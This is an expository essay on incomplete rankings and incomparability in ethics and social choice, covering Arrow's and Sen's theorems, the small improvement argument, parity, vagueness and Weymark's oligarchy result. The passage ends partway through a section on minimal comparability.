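# Incomplete rankings and incomparability as responses to impossibility theorems in ethics and social choice

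## What does it mean to leave two outcomes unranked?

An impossibility theorem shows that several conditions cannot all hold together, although each looks reasonable alone. The best-known example comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking can meet five conditions at once. None of the five seems severe on its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Philosophers have since proved similar theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people live and how well their lives go.

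Anyone who accepts an impossibility proof has to give up at least one of its conditions. One candidate is completeness, the requirement that of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Some economists and philosophers reject completeness and hold that certain pairs of outcomes are unranked, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They hope that a ranking with such gaps can satisfy all the remaining conditions.

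### How an impossibility proof works

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen published the liberal paradox in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers it at length. In the paradox, two men, Lewd and Prude, disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants Lewd to read it.

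Suppose the social ranking respects two principles. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. If two outcomes differ only in whether a certain person reads the book, the one that person prefers is better. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better. Likewise, "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it", because Prude prefers not to read it. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it", and each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

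Leaving pairs unranked does not help here, because the two principles directly require all three verdicts and Sen's theorem does not assume completeness. Incompleteness can help only against a proof that relies on completeness. Such proofs often use completeness in one short step, which goes from "y is not better than x" to "x is at least as good as y". As Weymark (1984) observes in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, the two claims are equivalent if the ranking is complete. Without completeness, the second does not follow from the first, because x and y may be unranked.

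### Completeness, transitivity and the fourth possibility

Economists write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Completeness means that for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Transitivity means that for all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The other comparisons are defined from this relation, as they are for preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). x is better than y (x ≻ y) if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and the two are equally good (x ∼ y) if x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

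Two outcomes, x and y, are unranked when neither is at least as good as the other. If only one is at least as good as the other, it is better, and if each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. Completeness rules out unranked pairs. A quasi-ordering is a ranking that is transitive and counts each outcome as at least as good as itself, and it may or may not have unranked pairs. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, calls a quasi-ordering with no unranked pairs an ordering.

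Authors also call unranked options incomparable, non-comparable or incommensurable. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) tries to clear up the confusion between incommensurable and incomparable. Strictly, two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. This is common and seldom stops people from ranking them. For example, someone who loves bananas and hates apples can rank a banana above an apple without a common unit.

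In Sen's own example of an unranked pair, a man named Ashraf can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf reasons as far as he can and concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this kind of gap in a ranking assertive, and he calls a gap tentative if more information or more thought might close it. Readers who think that the thousand lives plainly come first can substitute another pair without changing the logical point.

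### Many complete rankings behind one incomplete one

An incomplete ranking arises naturally from a set of complete rankings, each an acceptable way to weigh what matters. It ranks x as at least as good as y if and only if all of these "admissible" rankings do.

Suppose that Ann ranks x over y over z, and Ben ranks y over z over x. Their unanimous verdicts are few.

| Pair | Ann | Ben | Unanimity |
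|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x is better | y is better | unranked |
| x and z | x is better | z is better | unranked |
| y and z | y is better | y is better | y is better |

Ann and Ben could stand for two citizens, two moral outlooks that one person is torn between, or two criteria for judging a policy. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), the members of the set are the tastes and attitudes to risk that one decision-maker, unsure of the future, might come to have.

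Unanimity always produces a quasi-ordering. If every admissible ranking puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then each puts x at least as high as z, because each is transitive. More surprisingly, the converse is also true. For every quasi-ordering, there is a set of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons it contains. Donaldson and Weymark proved this in 1998, and Bossert found another proof a year later. He first groups equally good options into classes, so that for any two classes, either one is better than the other or they are unranked. A theorem that Dushnik and Miller proved in 1941 then yields the complete rankings of the classes. One can also always fill the gaps in a quasi-ordering without changing any comparison it already contains. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) formalises that result so that a computer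 can check it.

Mathematically, then, saying that some outcomes are unranked commits us only to a set of complete rankings that disagree. But the theorem does not show that anyone should care about the rankings in the set, and it does not pick out a unique set. For example, if Cleo joins Ann and Ben and ranks y over x over z, the last column of the table stays the same.

One could try to fill the gaps in the ranking by giving each person's first choice three points, the second two and the third one. Then x gets four points, y five and z three, and the ranking is complete, with y on top. But ten, two and one would express Ann's order of preference just as well, and with those numbers x wins. Completing the ranking this way requires knowing how much Ann's preference for x over y counts against Ben's opposite preference, and Arrow thought that such comparisons between people made no sense.

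### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

In Ann and Ben's table, y is unranked against x and x is unranked against z, yet y is better than z. Being unranked is therefore not transitive. The unranked pairs can't all be ties, because in any transitive ranking, if x were exactly as good as both y and z, then y and z would be equally good. No single scale of value can represent the table either, because a scale that put x level with both y and z would also put y and z level with each other.

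The pattern can also appear in one person's judgements. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* compares saving a human life, winning a sum of money and winning a larger sum. Someone may judge the larger sum better than the smaller but leave both unranked against saving the life. The small improvement argument starts from judgements like these to argue that unranked pairs really exist.

The difference between unranked and equally good options can also appear in what people choose. Suppose one may choose any option that no available option beats. When only x and z are on offer, one may choose either. If y, which beats z but not x, is added, one may still choose x but not z. If x and z were equally good, one could choose either both or neither of them permissibly. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, makes this a condition on choice, requiring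 that if an agent is indifferent between two options, either both are choosable or neither is. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued along such lines that an observer of someone's choices may be able to tell indifference from an inability to rank.

A single choice is much weaker evidence. A person who has to take x or y will take one of them, and economists have often inferred from this that her preferences are complete. Bradley objects that the inference fails whenever her preferences permit more than one choice. Letting people pick several options at once also leaves the question open. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 laboratory subjects 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many items from each as they liked. For 100 subjects, discarding at most 15 of the 50 choices would make the rest fully consistent with textbook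 maximisation. Gerasimou classes 83% of these subjects as indifferent between at least two items, but this assumes that they could rank everything on the menu. Someone who could not rank two items might well have selected both.

Bradley also thinks that those who drop completeness should drop transitivity too, because transitivity can force a comparison where none is appropriate. He imagines a teacher who has only rough marks for three pupils and ranks one above another in a subject only if their ranges of marks do not overlap. The first pupil is clearly better than the second at maths and not clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks the first higher. The second and third are each clearly better in one subject, so she ranks them the same. The first and third have overlapping ranges in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank the first above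 the third. Bradley would ask only for Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a "better than".

The example depends on the teacher judging the second and third pupils the "same". If she left them unranked instead, which seems at least as natural when each wins one subject, her verdicts would follow the pattern in Ann and Ben's table and would be transitive. Weymark and many others who give up completeness keep full transitivity, and this case alone gives them little reason to change.

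### Optimal and maximal options

An incomplete ranking requires a choice between two ideas that coincide in a complete ranking. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better than it. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. In Ann and Ben's case, neither x nor y is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other, and z is not optimal because y is better than z. But no option is better than x or y, so both are maximal.

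A quasi-ordering of finitely many options always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. If you start at any option and keep moving to one that beats your current option, transitivity prevents you from returning to an option you have left. With finitely many options, the moves must end, and they end at a maximal option. Weymark counts this result among the justifications for studying incomplete social rankings. He adds that if any option is optimal, meaning at least as good as every other, the optimal and the maximal options are the same.

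Gaps low in a ranking may therefore do no harm. A person who prefers one of five objects to the other four doesn't need to rank those four. Gaps in a ranking that people share can also be harmless. Sen points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree firmly that abolishing slavery was an improvement, although he imagines that Smith would have left more room for markets in the society that followed. On Sen's account, much of public life needs only this kind of partial agreement.

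Ann and Ben have a harder problem, because their disagreement reaches the top of the ranking. If they recorded each disagreement as a tie, their ranking would be complete but not transitive, since x would tie with both y and z while y ranked above z. If they leave the pairs unranked, the ranking is transitive but incomplete. The maximal options are x and y either way, and Weymark notes that whether a pair is tied or unranked never affects which options are maximal. Leaving the pairs unranked therefore gives Ann and Ben a consistent ranking but no further help in deciding what to do.

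Sen accepts that the choice among maximal options "cannot be guided by reasoning alone", and he sees nothing to regret in that. He recalls Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. It should have eaten either one. But it matters little which haystack the ass eats, whereas if x and y are policies, choosing one of them overrides Ann or Ben.

If people choose between unranked options by a consistent rule, the rule may amount to the kind of complete ranking that a theorem like Arrow's rules out. Tossing a coin need not produce a ranking, but then none of the values at stake guides the choice. It is therefore unclear whether giving up completeness removes the conflict that an impossibility theorem exposes or moves it to the choice among the maximal options.

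## Are some outcomes truly unranked, or is their ranking vague or unknown?

A ranking with gaps is logically consistent, but this does not show that any outcomes are truly unranked. If someone cannot say which of two careers is better, the careers may be truly unranked, the word "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or one career may be better without her knowing it. Philosophers who believe in real gaps rely mostly on the small improvement argument.

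### The small improvement argument

According to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's *The case for comparability* (2022), Ronald de Sousa first stated the argument in 1974. He used it against the assumption that rational preferences are complete. Joseph Raz applied it to value in the 1980s. In the 2022 essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz call it the most influential argument for incommensurability. Ruth Chang's version compares a career as a clarinetist with one as a lawyer, and it has three premises.

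1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more in salary is better than the original clarinet career.
3. The improved clarinet career is not better than the legal career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Then anything better than the clarinet career would also be better than the legal career. By premise 2, the improved clarinet career would be better than the legal career, which contradicts premise 3. So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better by premise 1, they are unranked.

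The reasoning depends on transitivity, which most participants in the debate accept, and hardly anyone disputes premise 2. So anyone who thinks the careers are ranked has to reject premise 1 or premise 3. If the ranking is complete and neither career is better, the two are exactly equal, and adding ten dollars to one would make it better.

| View | The three premises | What the chooser may do |
|---|---|---|
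| Incomparability | All true | Take either career |
| Parity | All true, but the careers are still comparable | Take either career, perhaps by committing herself to it |
| Permissible preference | All true | Prefer either career and take it |
| Vagueness | 1 or 3 is false, but it is vague which | It is vague which career she ought to take |
| Ignorance | 1 or 3 is false, but nobody knows which | Take the better career, if she can find out which it is |

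### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that such options are incomparable. He also gives a separate reason to expect gaps. On his account, a close relationship depends partly on refusing to trade it for money, so a person who would put a price on time with her spouse does not fully have that kind of relationship. This is weak evidence for a gap, because someone who refuses any sum for an evening with her husband may think the evening is better than the money.

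Chang also accepts the three premises but denies that the options are incomparable. She had already argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) that no two bearers of value are incomparable. She holds that a comparison always concerns some particular respect. Paris may be better than Slough as a place for a romantic weekend, but it is not simply better. Two careers can be compared, unlike the colour blue and the number four, which cannot be compared for taste.

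Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that the hard cases are comparable. She starts with a novelist and a poet who are not equally good, though neither is better. She then describes a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the last in one quality, ending with one so bad that the poet is clearly better and the two are therefore comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one quality cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so she reasons back up the series that the poet and the original novelist must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

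Critics suspect that this argument has the same fault as the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Likewise, each step in Chang's chain may seem to preserve comparability even though it fails somewhere along the chain. If "comparable" is vague, the principle about small changes is much less secure than it looks.

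The dispute between Raz and Chang makes no difference to an impossibility theorem. If two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so they are still unranked in the sense relevant to the theorem. Dorr and colleagues therefore count Chang as a believer in incomparability.

The difference matters more for choosing. Chang thinks that a person whose options are on a par can commit herself to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. By committing herself to the independence of a designer's life, for example, she may make it the best career for her. She may instead "drift" into a career, choosing it for the reasons that already favored it without committing herself. In both cases, she isn't trying to find out which career was already best.

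### Permission to prefer either

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains gaps in rankings by the preferences people are required or permitted to have. On his account, x is better than y if and only if one is required to prefer x. The two are on a par if one is permitted to prefer x and also permitted to prefer y. For example, one person may prefer a career as a clarinetist and another a career in law, without either making a mistake. When he also counts indifference and the absence of any preference, Rabinowicz finds 15 possible relations between two options.

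In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz represent comparisons by the set of all permissible preference orderings. This is formally a set of admissible rankings like Ann and Ben's, but each ranking stands for preferences that a person may reasonably have. Unranked pairs can then differ from one another. If almost all permissible orderings put x above y, x is almost better than y, but if they split evenly, it is not. Hájek and Rabinowicz therefore say that commensurability comes in degrees, and their model allows for infinitely many.

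"Almost better" is not transitive, although "better" is. Suppose that a hundred options stand in a circle and that there are a hundred permissible orderings, each starting at a different option and running clockwise. Each option ranks above its clockwise neighbour in 99 of the 100 orderings, so it is almost better than that neighbour, yet a series of such steps leads back to the starting point. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature against an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that enough lives barely worth living are better than any population of wonderful ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call degrees of commensurability a step forward but argue that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

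Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's definition of "better". Suppose that some permissible orderings put x above y and all the others rank them equally. Nobody is required to prefer x, so on his definition x is not better. But every permissible ordering puts x level with y or higher, and none puts y higher, which would normally be enough to make x better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. He could avoid it by defining only "at least as good as" through the orderings and deriving "better" from it in the usual way. He would then have to say that x can be better than y even when it is permissible to be indifferent between them.

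### A vague ranking

John Broome argued in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1998) that in hard cases the ranking is vague and the outcomes are not truly unranked. He restates the view in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz. He compares a reddish orange with a strip of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours near the purple end are definitely not. For some colours in between, it is vague whether they are redder. Broome thinks that "better" works in the same way.

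He uses supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness. A vague word has many sharpenings, which are precise meanings that fit the way people use it. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Some sharpenings of "better" put the clarinet career above the legal one and others put it below, so neither career is definitely better. But every sharpening ranks the two, so it is definitely true that either one is better or they are equally good.

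On this view completeness is true. Each sharpening is a complete ranking, so it must violate at least one of the other conditions of any impossibility theorem that applies to it. Different sharpenings may violate different conditions, so it may be vague which condition fails, but it is definite that at least one does. If all apparent gaps in the ranking are due to vagueness, we cannot escape the theorems by giving up completeness.

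Broome's original argument used what he called the collapsing principle, according to which, if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. For example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. If the journey is safe enough, leaving is definitely better, and if it is dangerous enough, staying is. If the options were truly unranked in a zone between these cases, the zone would have vague edges, because "better" is plainly vague. Near the safer edge, staying would definitely not be better than leaving, but it would be unclear whether leaving was better than staying. By the collapsing principle, leaving would then definitely be better, so there could be no such unclear cases. Broome concluded that there is no unranked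 zone.

Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the collapsing principle is either false or empty. He imagines caring only that his holiday destination is a large country, not how large it is. China is large, Ireland is not and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better. France must then be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China shows that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

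Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, but he calls Elson's example highly contrived and thinks that the principle may hold in common cases. Dorr and colleagues give an example with an ordinary comparison. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown to a statue, and it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The principle implies that the statue is heavier than the old bronze alone but lighter than the old bronze and the crown together, as if only some of the crown belonged to it. But the vagueness here lies in what counts as the statue, not in "heavier", so Broome could perhaps restrict his principle to exclude this case. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the principle leads to contradictions but still finds it implausible. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how a model of value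 can contain both vagueness and real gaps.

One can hold Broome's view without the principle. Elson does so in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* because he thinks vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about the hard cases. Broome also relies on other considerations in his chapter. One is that vagueness explains why the case for leaving gets gradually stronger as the journey gets safer, since more and more sharpenings favour leaving. A zone of real gaps does not by itself provide this gradation, but it could if one added degrees of commensurability, because more and more permissible orderings could favour leaving in the same way.

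Broome's main consideration is a pair of choices. On the first day, the student can stay or make a fairly safe journey, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous journey over staying. He ends up with something definitely worse than the safe journey he could have made. If staying is truly unranked against both journeys, each choice was permissible and he seems to have done nothing wrong. If the ranking is instead vague, every sharpening still puts the safe journey above the dangerous one, so it must also put the safe journey above staying or staying above the dangerous journey. On every sharpening, then, one of his two choices was wrong, so he definitely went wrong, although it is not definite on which day.

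Rabinowicz can reach a similar verdict, because no single permissible ordering supports both choices. Broome replies that the student may have changed his mind overnight, from one permissible ordering to another, and that this need not be irrational.

Chang draws the opposite lesson from such cases. She thinks people may rationally change direction in life even when they lose something by it, and that hard choices give them the freedom to do so. A designer who turned down a banking job may later take a similar one without the bonus. On Chang's view the designer has made no mistake, and vagueness is a poor account of hard choices because it implies that she has. This example can't show whether Broome or Chang is right, because they start from different judgements about whether the designer has done something wrong.

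Chang's other objection to vagueness is that people can settle borderline cases by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, one may stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But a teacher who cannot rank two very different finger paintings does not settle which is more beautiful by declaring that it is Timmy's. This seems right about beauty, but it does not show that the ranking isn't vague. The line between good careers and those that are not is surely vague, as Dorr and colleagues point out, and disagreements near that line are no less substantive than disagreements about which career is better.

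### A ranking that nobody knows

Perhaps one career is better, or they are exactly equal, but nobody can tell which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this a minority position among philosophers. The usual objection is that the choice would be hard even with full information. Sartre's student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, and still find it hard to choose.

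That objection is weaker than it looks. The student might know all these facts and still not know how much each one matters, which is the kind of ignorance the view needs. A better objection is that it is hard to believe in an exact point at which one more dollar makes a clarinet career better than a legal one. Dorr and colleagues answer that an exact point at which a career becomes good is just as hard to believe in, yet if every career is either good or not good, then somewhere a single cent makes the difference. People who accept such a point for "good" have little reason to reject one for "better".

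On the view that the ranking exists but is unknown, it makes sense for the chooser to look for it. If she has to decide before she finds it, she faces ordinary uncertainty. On the other views, more thought may change what she prefers or commits herself to, but it need not uncover an existing answer.

### The case for completeness

Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome and argue that no comparative in ordinary language allows gaps. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which says that if two things can be assessed for some quality at all, then one has at least as much of it as the other. Nebel, one of the three, once thought otherwise, and suggested in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015) that Einstein and Bach might be geniuses on a par.

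Their first argument is that people readily infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be unranked, the first statement could be true and the second false, so the inference would be a mistake. Someone who believes in gaps might reply that saying "as good as" takes for granted that the papers are comparable. But then, when each paper is better in some ways, it should sound odd to say "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−", and it doesn't.

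The second argument starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good, which they call Strong Monotonicity. Suppose that the clarinet career with ten dollars more is good, while the original is not. If a legal career is good, it is better than the original clarinet career. If it is not good, it is worse than the improved one. So it cannot be unranked against both, and the small improvement argument fails at the line between good and not good. But the judgements behind the argument seem no less convincing there than anywhere else. Similar principles hold for "very good" and "one of the best", so the argument would have to fail at many such lines.

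A believer in gaps can reject Strong Monotonicity. Suppose a career counts as good if it is at least as good as some standard career. A legal career that is unranked against the standard is then not good. A clarinet career slightly better than the standard is good, but it may still be unranked against the legal career. "Good" could coherently work this way in an incomplete ranking. However, "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier than Sam" would no longer be a safe inference, though nearly everyone treats it as one. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, also reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility of gaps.

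Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why the premises of the small improvement argument seem true. They compare them with the remark that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either. Someone who says this is not contradicting himself, because he means that the man is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, "neither career is better" may mean only that neither is definitely better, which is compatible with a complete ranking. They also suggest that people often speak of equality loosely. A hiring committee may call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would have broken the tie.

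This explanation is plausible, and it weakens the small improvement argument considerably, but it does not show that every useful ranking is complete. Dorr and colleagues mention that logicians call one proposition "stronger" than another if it entails the other but not vice versa. This leaves many pairs of propositions unranked, but Dorr and colleagues treat the usage as a technical one that does not conflict with their principle. An economist can likewise stipulate a social ranking by unanimity, like Ann and Ben's, and it will have gaps even if the ordinary word "better" allows none.

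## What is left of Arrow's theorem if the social ranking may be incomplete?

Arrow required the social ranking to be complete, so his theorem does not rule out a ranking by unanimity like Ann and Ben's. Without completeness, a rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. In 1984 Weymark worked out which rules do. Each of these rules gives some people a veto, and a rule that treats everyone equally gives everyone a veto.

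### Arrow's conditions

Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any combination of individual rankings into a social ranking of the same options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem lists five conditions on such a rule.

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the social ranking is always complete and transitive.
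3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x is socially better than y.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always copies, whatever everyone else prefers.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

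Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition. Suppose Ann ranks x over y over z, Ben ranks y over z over x, and a third person, Dan, ranks z over x over y. Ann and Dan prefer x to y, Ann and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Dan prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Giving three points to each person's first choice, two to their second and one to their third always produces a complete and transitive ranking, but it fails the fifth condition. With Ann and Ben alone, y beats x by five points to four. If Ben moves x above z and changes nothing else, x and y tie at five points each, although neither person has changed how they rank x against y.

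### A group with vetoes

Weymark allowed the social ranking to be incomplete but still required it to be transitive, which makes it a quasi-ordering. He proved that any rule satisfying this requirement, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence has exactly one oligarchy. If all members of this group strictly prefer x to y, then x is socially better than y, whatever anyone else prefers. If even one member strictly prefers x to y, then y is not socially at least as good as x. So when two members have opposite strict preferences about x and y, the pair is unranked.

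A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, so the dictatorial rules in Arrow's theorem are still allowed, but the oligarchy can now be larger. People outside it can affect the ranking of two options only when some member is indifferent between them.

### Where the vetoes come from

A group is decisive if, for every pair x and y, x is socially better than y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y. The proof relies on what Sen named the field expansion lemma. By this lemma, a group is decisive if the social ranking matches its members' shared strict preference on one pair when everyone else has the opposite preference.

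To see why, suppose the social ranking places x above y whenever everyone in a group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take a third option, z. Let the members rank x over y over z, and let everyone else put y on top and order x and z however they like. Then x is socially better than y by assumption, and y is better than z by weak Pareto, so x is better than z by transitivity. By independence, this last ranking depends only on how people rank x against z, and the people outside the group could have ranked those two in any way. So x is socially better than z whenever everyone in the group prefers x to z, whatever the others prefer. Similar steps extend the group's power to every pair.

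The proof next establishes the vetoes. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Because the population is finite, there is a smallest decisive group. If it has one member, that person is a dictator and so has a veto. If it has more, suppose that at least one member prefers x to y and that some other members do not. Suppose also, for contradiction, that y is socially at least as good as x. Weymark picks another option, w, and considers a case in which people rank it as follows.

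| People | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| Members who prefer x to y | x over w over y |
| Members who prefer y to x | y over x over w |
| Members indifferent between x and y | x and y level, both over w |
| Everyone outside the group | w over y, with x wherever their view of x and y puts it |

Nobody's ranking of x against y has changed, so by independence y is still socially at least as good as x. Every member ranks x above w, so x is socially better than w, and by transitivity so is y. But the only people who prefer y to w are the members who do not prefer x to y, and everyone else prefers w to y. By the lemma, these members are therefore decisive, which is impossible because they form a smaller group than the smallest decisive group. So y can't be socially at least as good as x, which means that each member has a veto.

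There can't be two oligarchies. If there were, everyone in one could prefer x to y while someone who belongs only to the other prefers y to x. The first group's agreement would make x socially better than y, but the dissenter's veto would prevent this.

Adding completeness gives Arrow's own theorem. If the social ranking were complete, x would be better than y whenever y was not at least as good as x. A member's veto would therefore be enough to rank x above y when that member preferred x, even if everyone else disagreed. By the lemma, that member would be decisive alone, so the smallest decisive group would have only one member, the dictator.

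### Equal treatment

A rule is anonymous if the social ranking stays the same when people swap their rankings. Suppose Ann belonged to the oligarchy and Ben did not. Under an anonymous rule, the group with Ben in Ann's place would have the same powers, so it would be a second oligarchy. Since there is only one, the oligarchy must contain everybody.

Weymark then strengthens the Pareto condition slightly. If everyone ranks x at least as high as y, then x must be socially at least as good as y, and if someone also strictly prefers x, then x must be socially better. With this change and anonymity, the only rule left is the strong Pareto rule, under which x is socially at least as good as y if and only if everyone ranks x at least as high as y. The "if" part follows from the strengthened Pareto condition. The "only if" part follows from the vetoes, since a single person who preferred y to x would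 prevent x from being socially at least as good.

This is the unanimity ranking that Ann and Ben already have. Weymark's result means that no rule can extend it to more pairs without violating one of his conditions, and none of those conditions looks easier to give up than completeness did.

Other information cannot fill the gaps either. Weymark observes that if no one is indifferent between two options, an oligarchic rule must rank them, or leave them unranked, on the basis of people's preferences between those two options alone. The rule cannot consider that x protects somebody's rights or that y divides income more equally. Knowing how strongly each person feels does not help unless strength of feeling can be compared between people. Measuring Ann's preferences on her own scale adds to her ranking of x and y only through comparison with a third option, and independence rules out using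 third options.

### Disagreement as a tie

Allan Gibbard had found a similar result in 1969 by weakening a different part of the second condition. The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed that social indifference need not be transitive. On his proposal, "better than" remains transitive, but x may be as good as both y and z even though y is better than z. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014), which stayed unpublished for decades, proves that with this change Arrow's remaining conditions again allow only oligarchies. Gibbard called them liberum veto oligarchies, after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its business. If the members agree about a pair, they decide its ranking, and if they disagree, the two options are equally good.

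Sen had earlier described the Pareto extension rule, the version of this that treats everyone equally. It counts x as at least as good as y if and only if someone strictly prefers x to y or everyone is indifferent between them. Weymark showed that Sen's result and Weymark's own have parallel proofs. The two rules satisfy the same conditions, apart from the demands on the social ranking. They give these results for Ann and Ben.

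| Pair | Ann | Ben | Strong Pareto rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x is better | y is better | unranked | equally good |
| x and z | x is better | z is better | unranked | equally good |
| y and z | y is better | y is better | y is better | y is better |

The Pareto extension rule ranks every pair of options, but it ranks x equal to both y and z while ranking y above z. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, prefer Weymark's approach because they find transitivity more compelling than completeness. They quote Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and add that the case against it is if anything stronger for societies than for individuals. They are right at least about Ann and Ben. If y is better than z, x cannot be equal in value to both, so Ann and Ben's disagreements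 cannot all be ties.

Allowing some kinds of gaps in the social ranking does not avoid Arrow's result. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2021) proves a version that drops completeness and requires only that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Any rule that always meets this condition, along with weak Pareto and independence, has a dictator. The proof replaces every gap with a tie. The condition ensures that the filled-in ranking is complete and transitive, so by Arrow's original theorem the filled-in rule has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the rule with gaps.

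So a rule avoids dictatorship only if some of the pairs it leaves unranked could not be ties. In Ann and Ben's case, y is not better than x and x is not better than z, yet y is better than z. The small improvement argument relies on the same pattern, where x is the legal career and y and z are the two clarinet careers. Someone who thinks that betterness never follows this pattern cannot use Weymark's way out.

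### Spreading power and ranking pairs

Gibbard did not think his theorem offered society a usable rule. Duddy and Piggins quote him as calling such an oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group". A small oligarchy gets its way whatever everyone else wants. A large one will rarely be unanimous, and if it contains everyone, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Gibbard's companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), calls the result "vastly unsatisfactory".

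Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading power over many people and ranking many pairs. A dictatorship can leave a pair unranked only when the dictator is indifferent, but it gives nobody else a say. The strong Pareto rule gives everyone a say but leaves unranked every pair on which two people have opposite preferences.

The share of pairs that a group can rank unanimously falls quickly as the group grows. Suppose, as a rough model, that nobody is indifferent and that each member's preference about a pair is an independent coin toss. A group of n members then agrees about a pair with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Two members would rank half of all pairs, five would rank one in 16 and ten would rank one in 512. People agree much more often than this model implies about whether famine is worse than plenty. But on questions that divide people at all, a large population almost always contains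 at least one person on each side. If 999 people out of a thousand prefer a hospital to a stadium and one prefers the stadium, the strong Pareto rule leaves the two projects unranked.

Holliday and Kelley accept that unanimity may suit some small committees that value it and can reach it, but they think giving every voter a veto is impractical elsewhere.

### Forbidding complete silence

One might try to rescue the approach by allowing gaps in the social ranking but limiting how many there can be. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, proposed a very weak limit called minimal comparability, which requires the social ranking to compare at least one pair of distinct options for every combination of individual rankings. This rules out only what Cato calls complete silence, a social ranking that compares no two distinct options.

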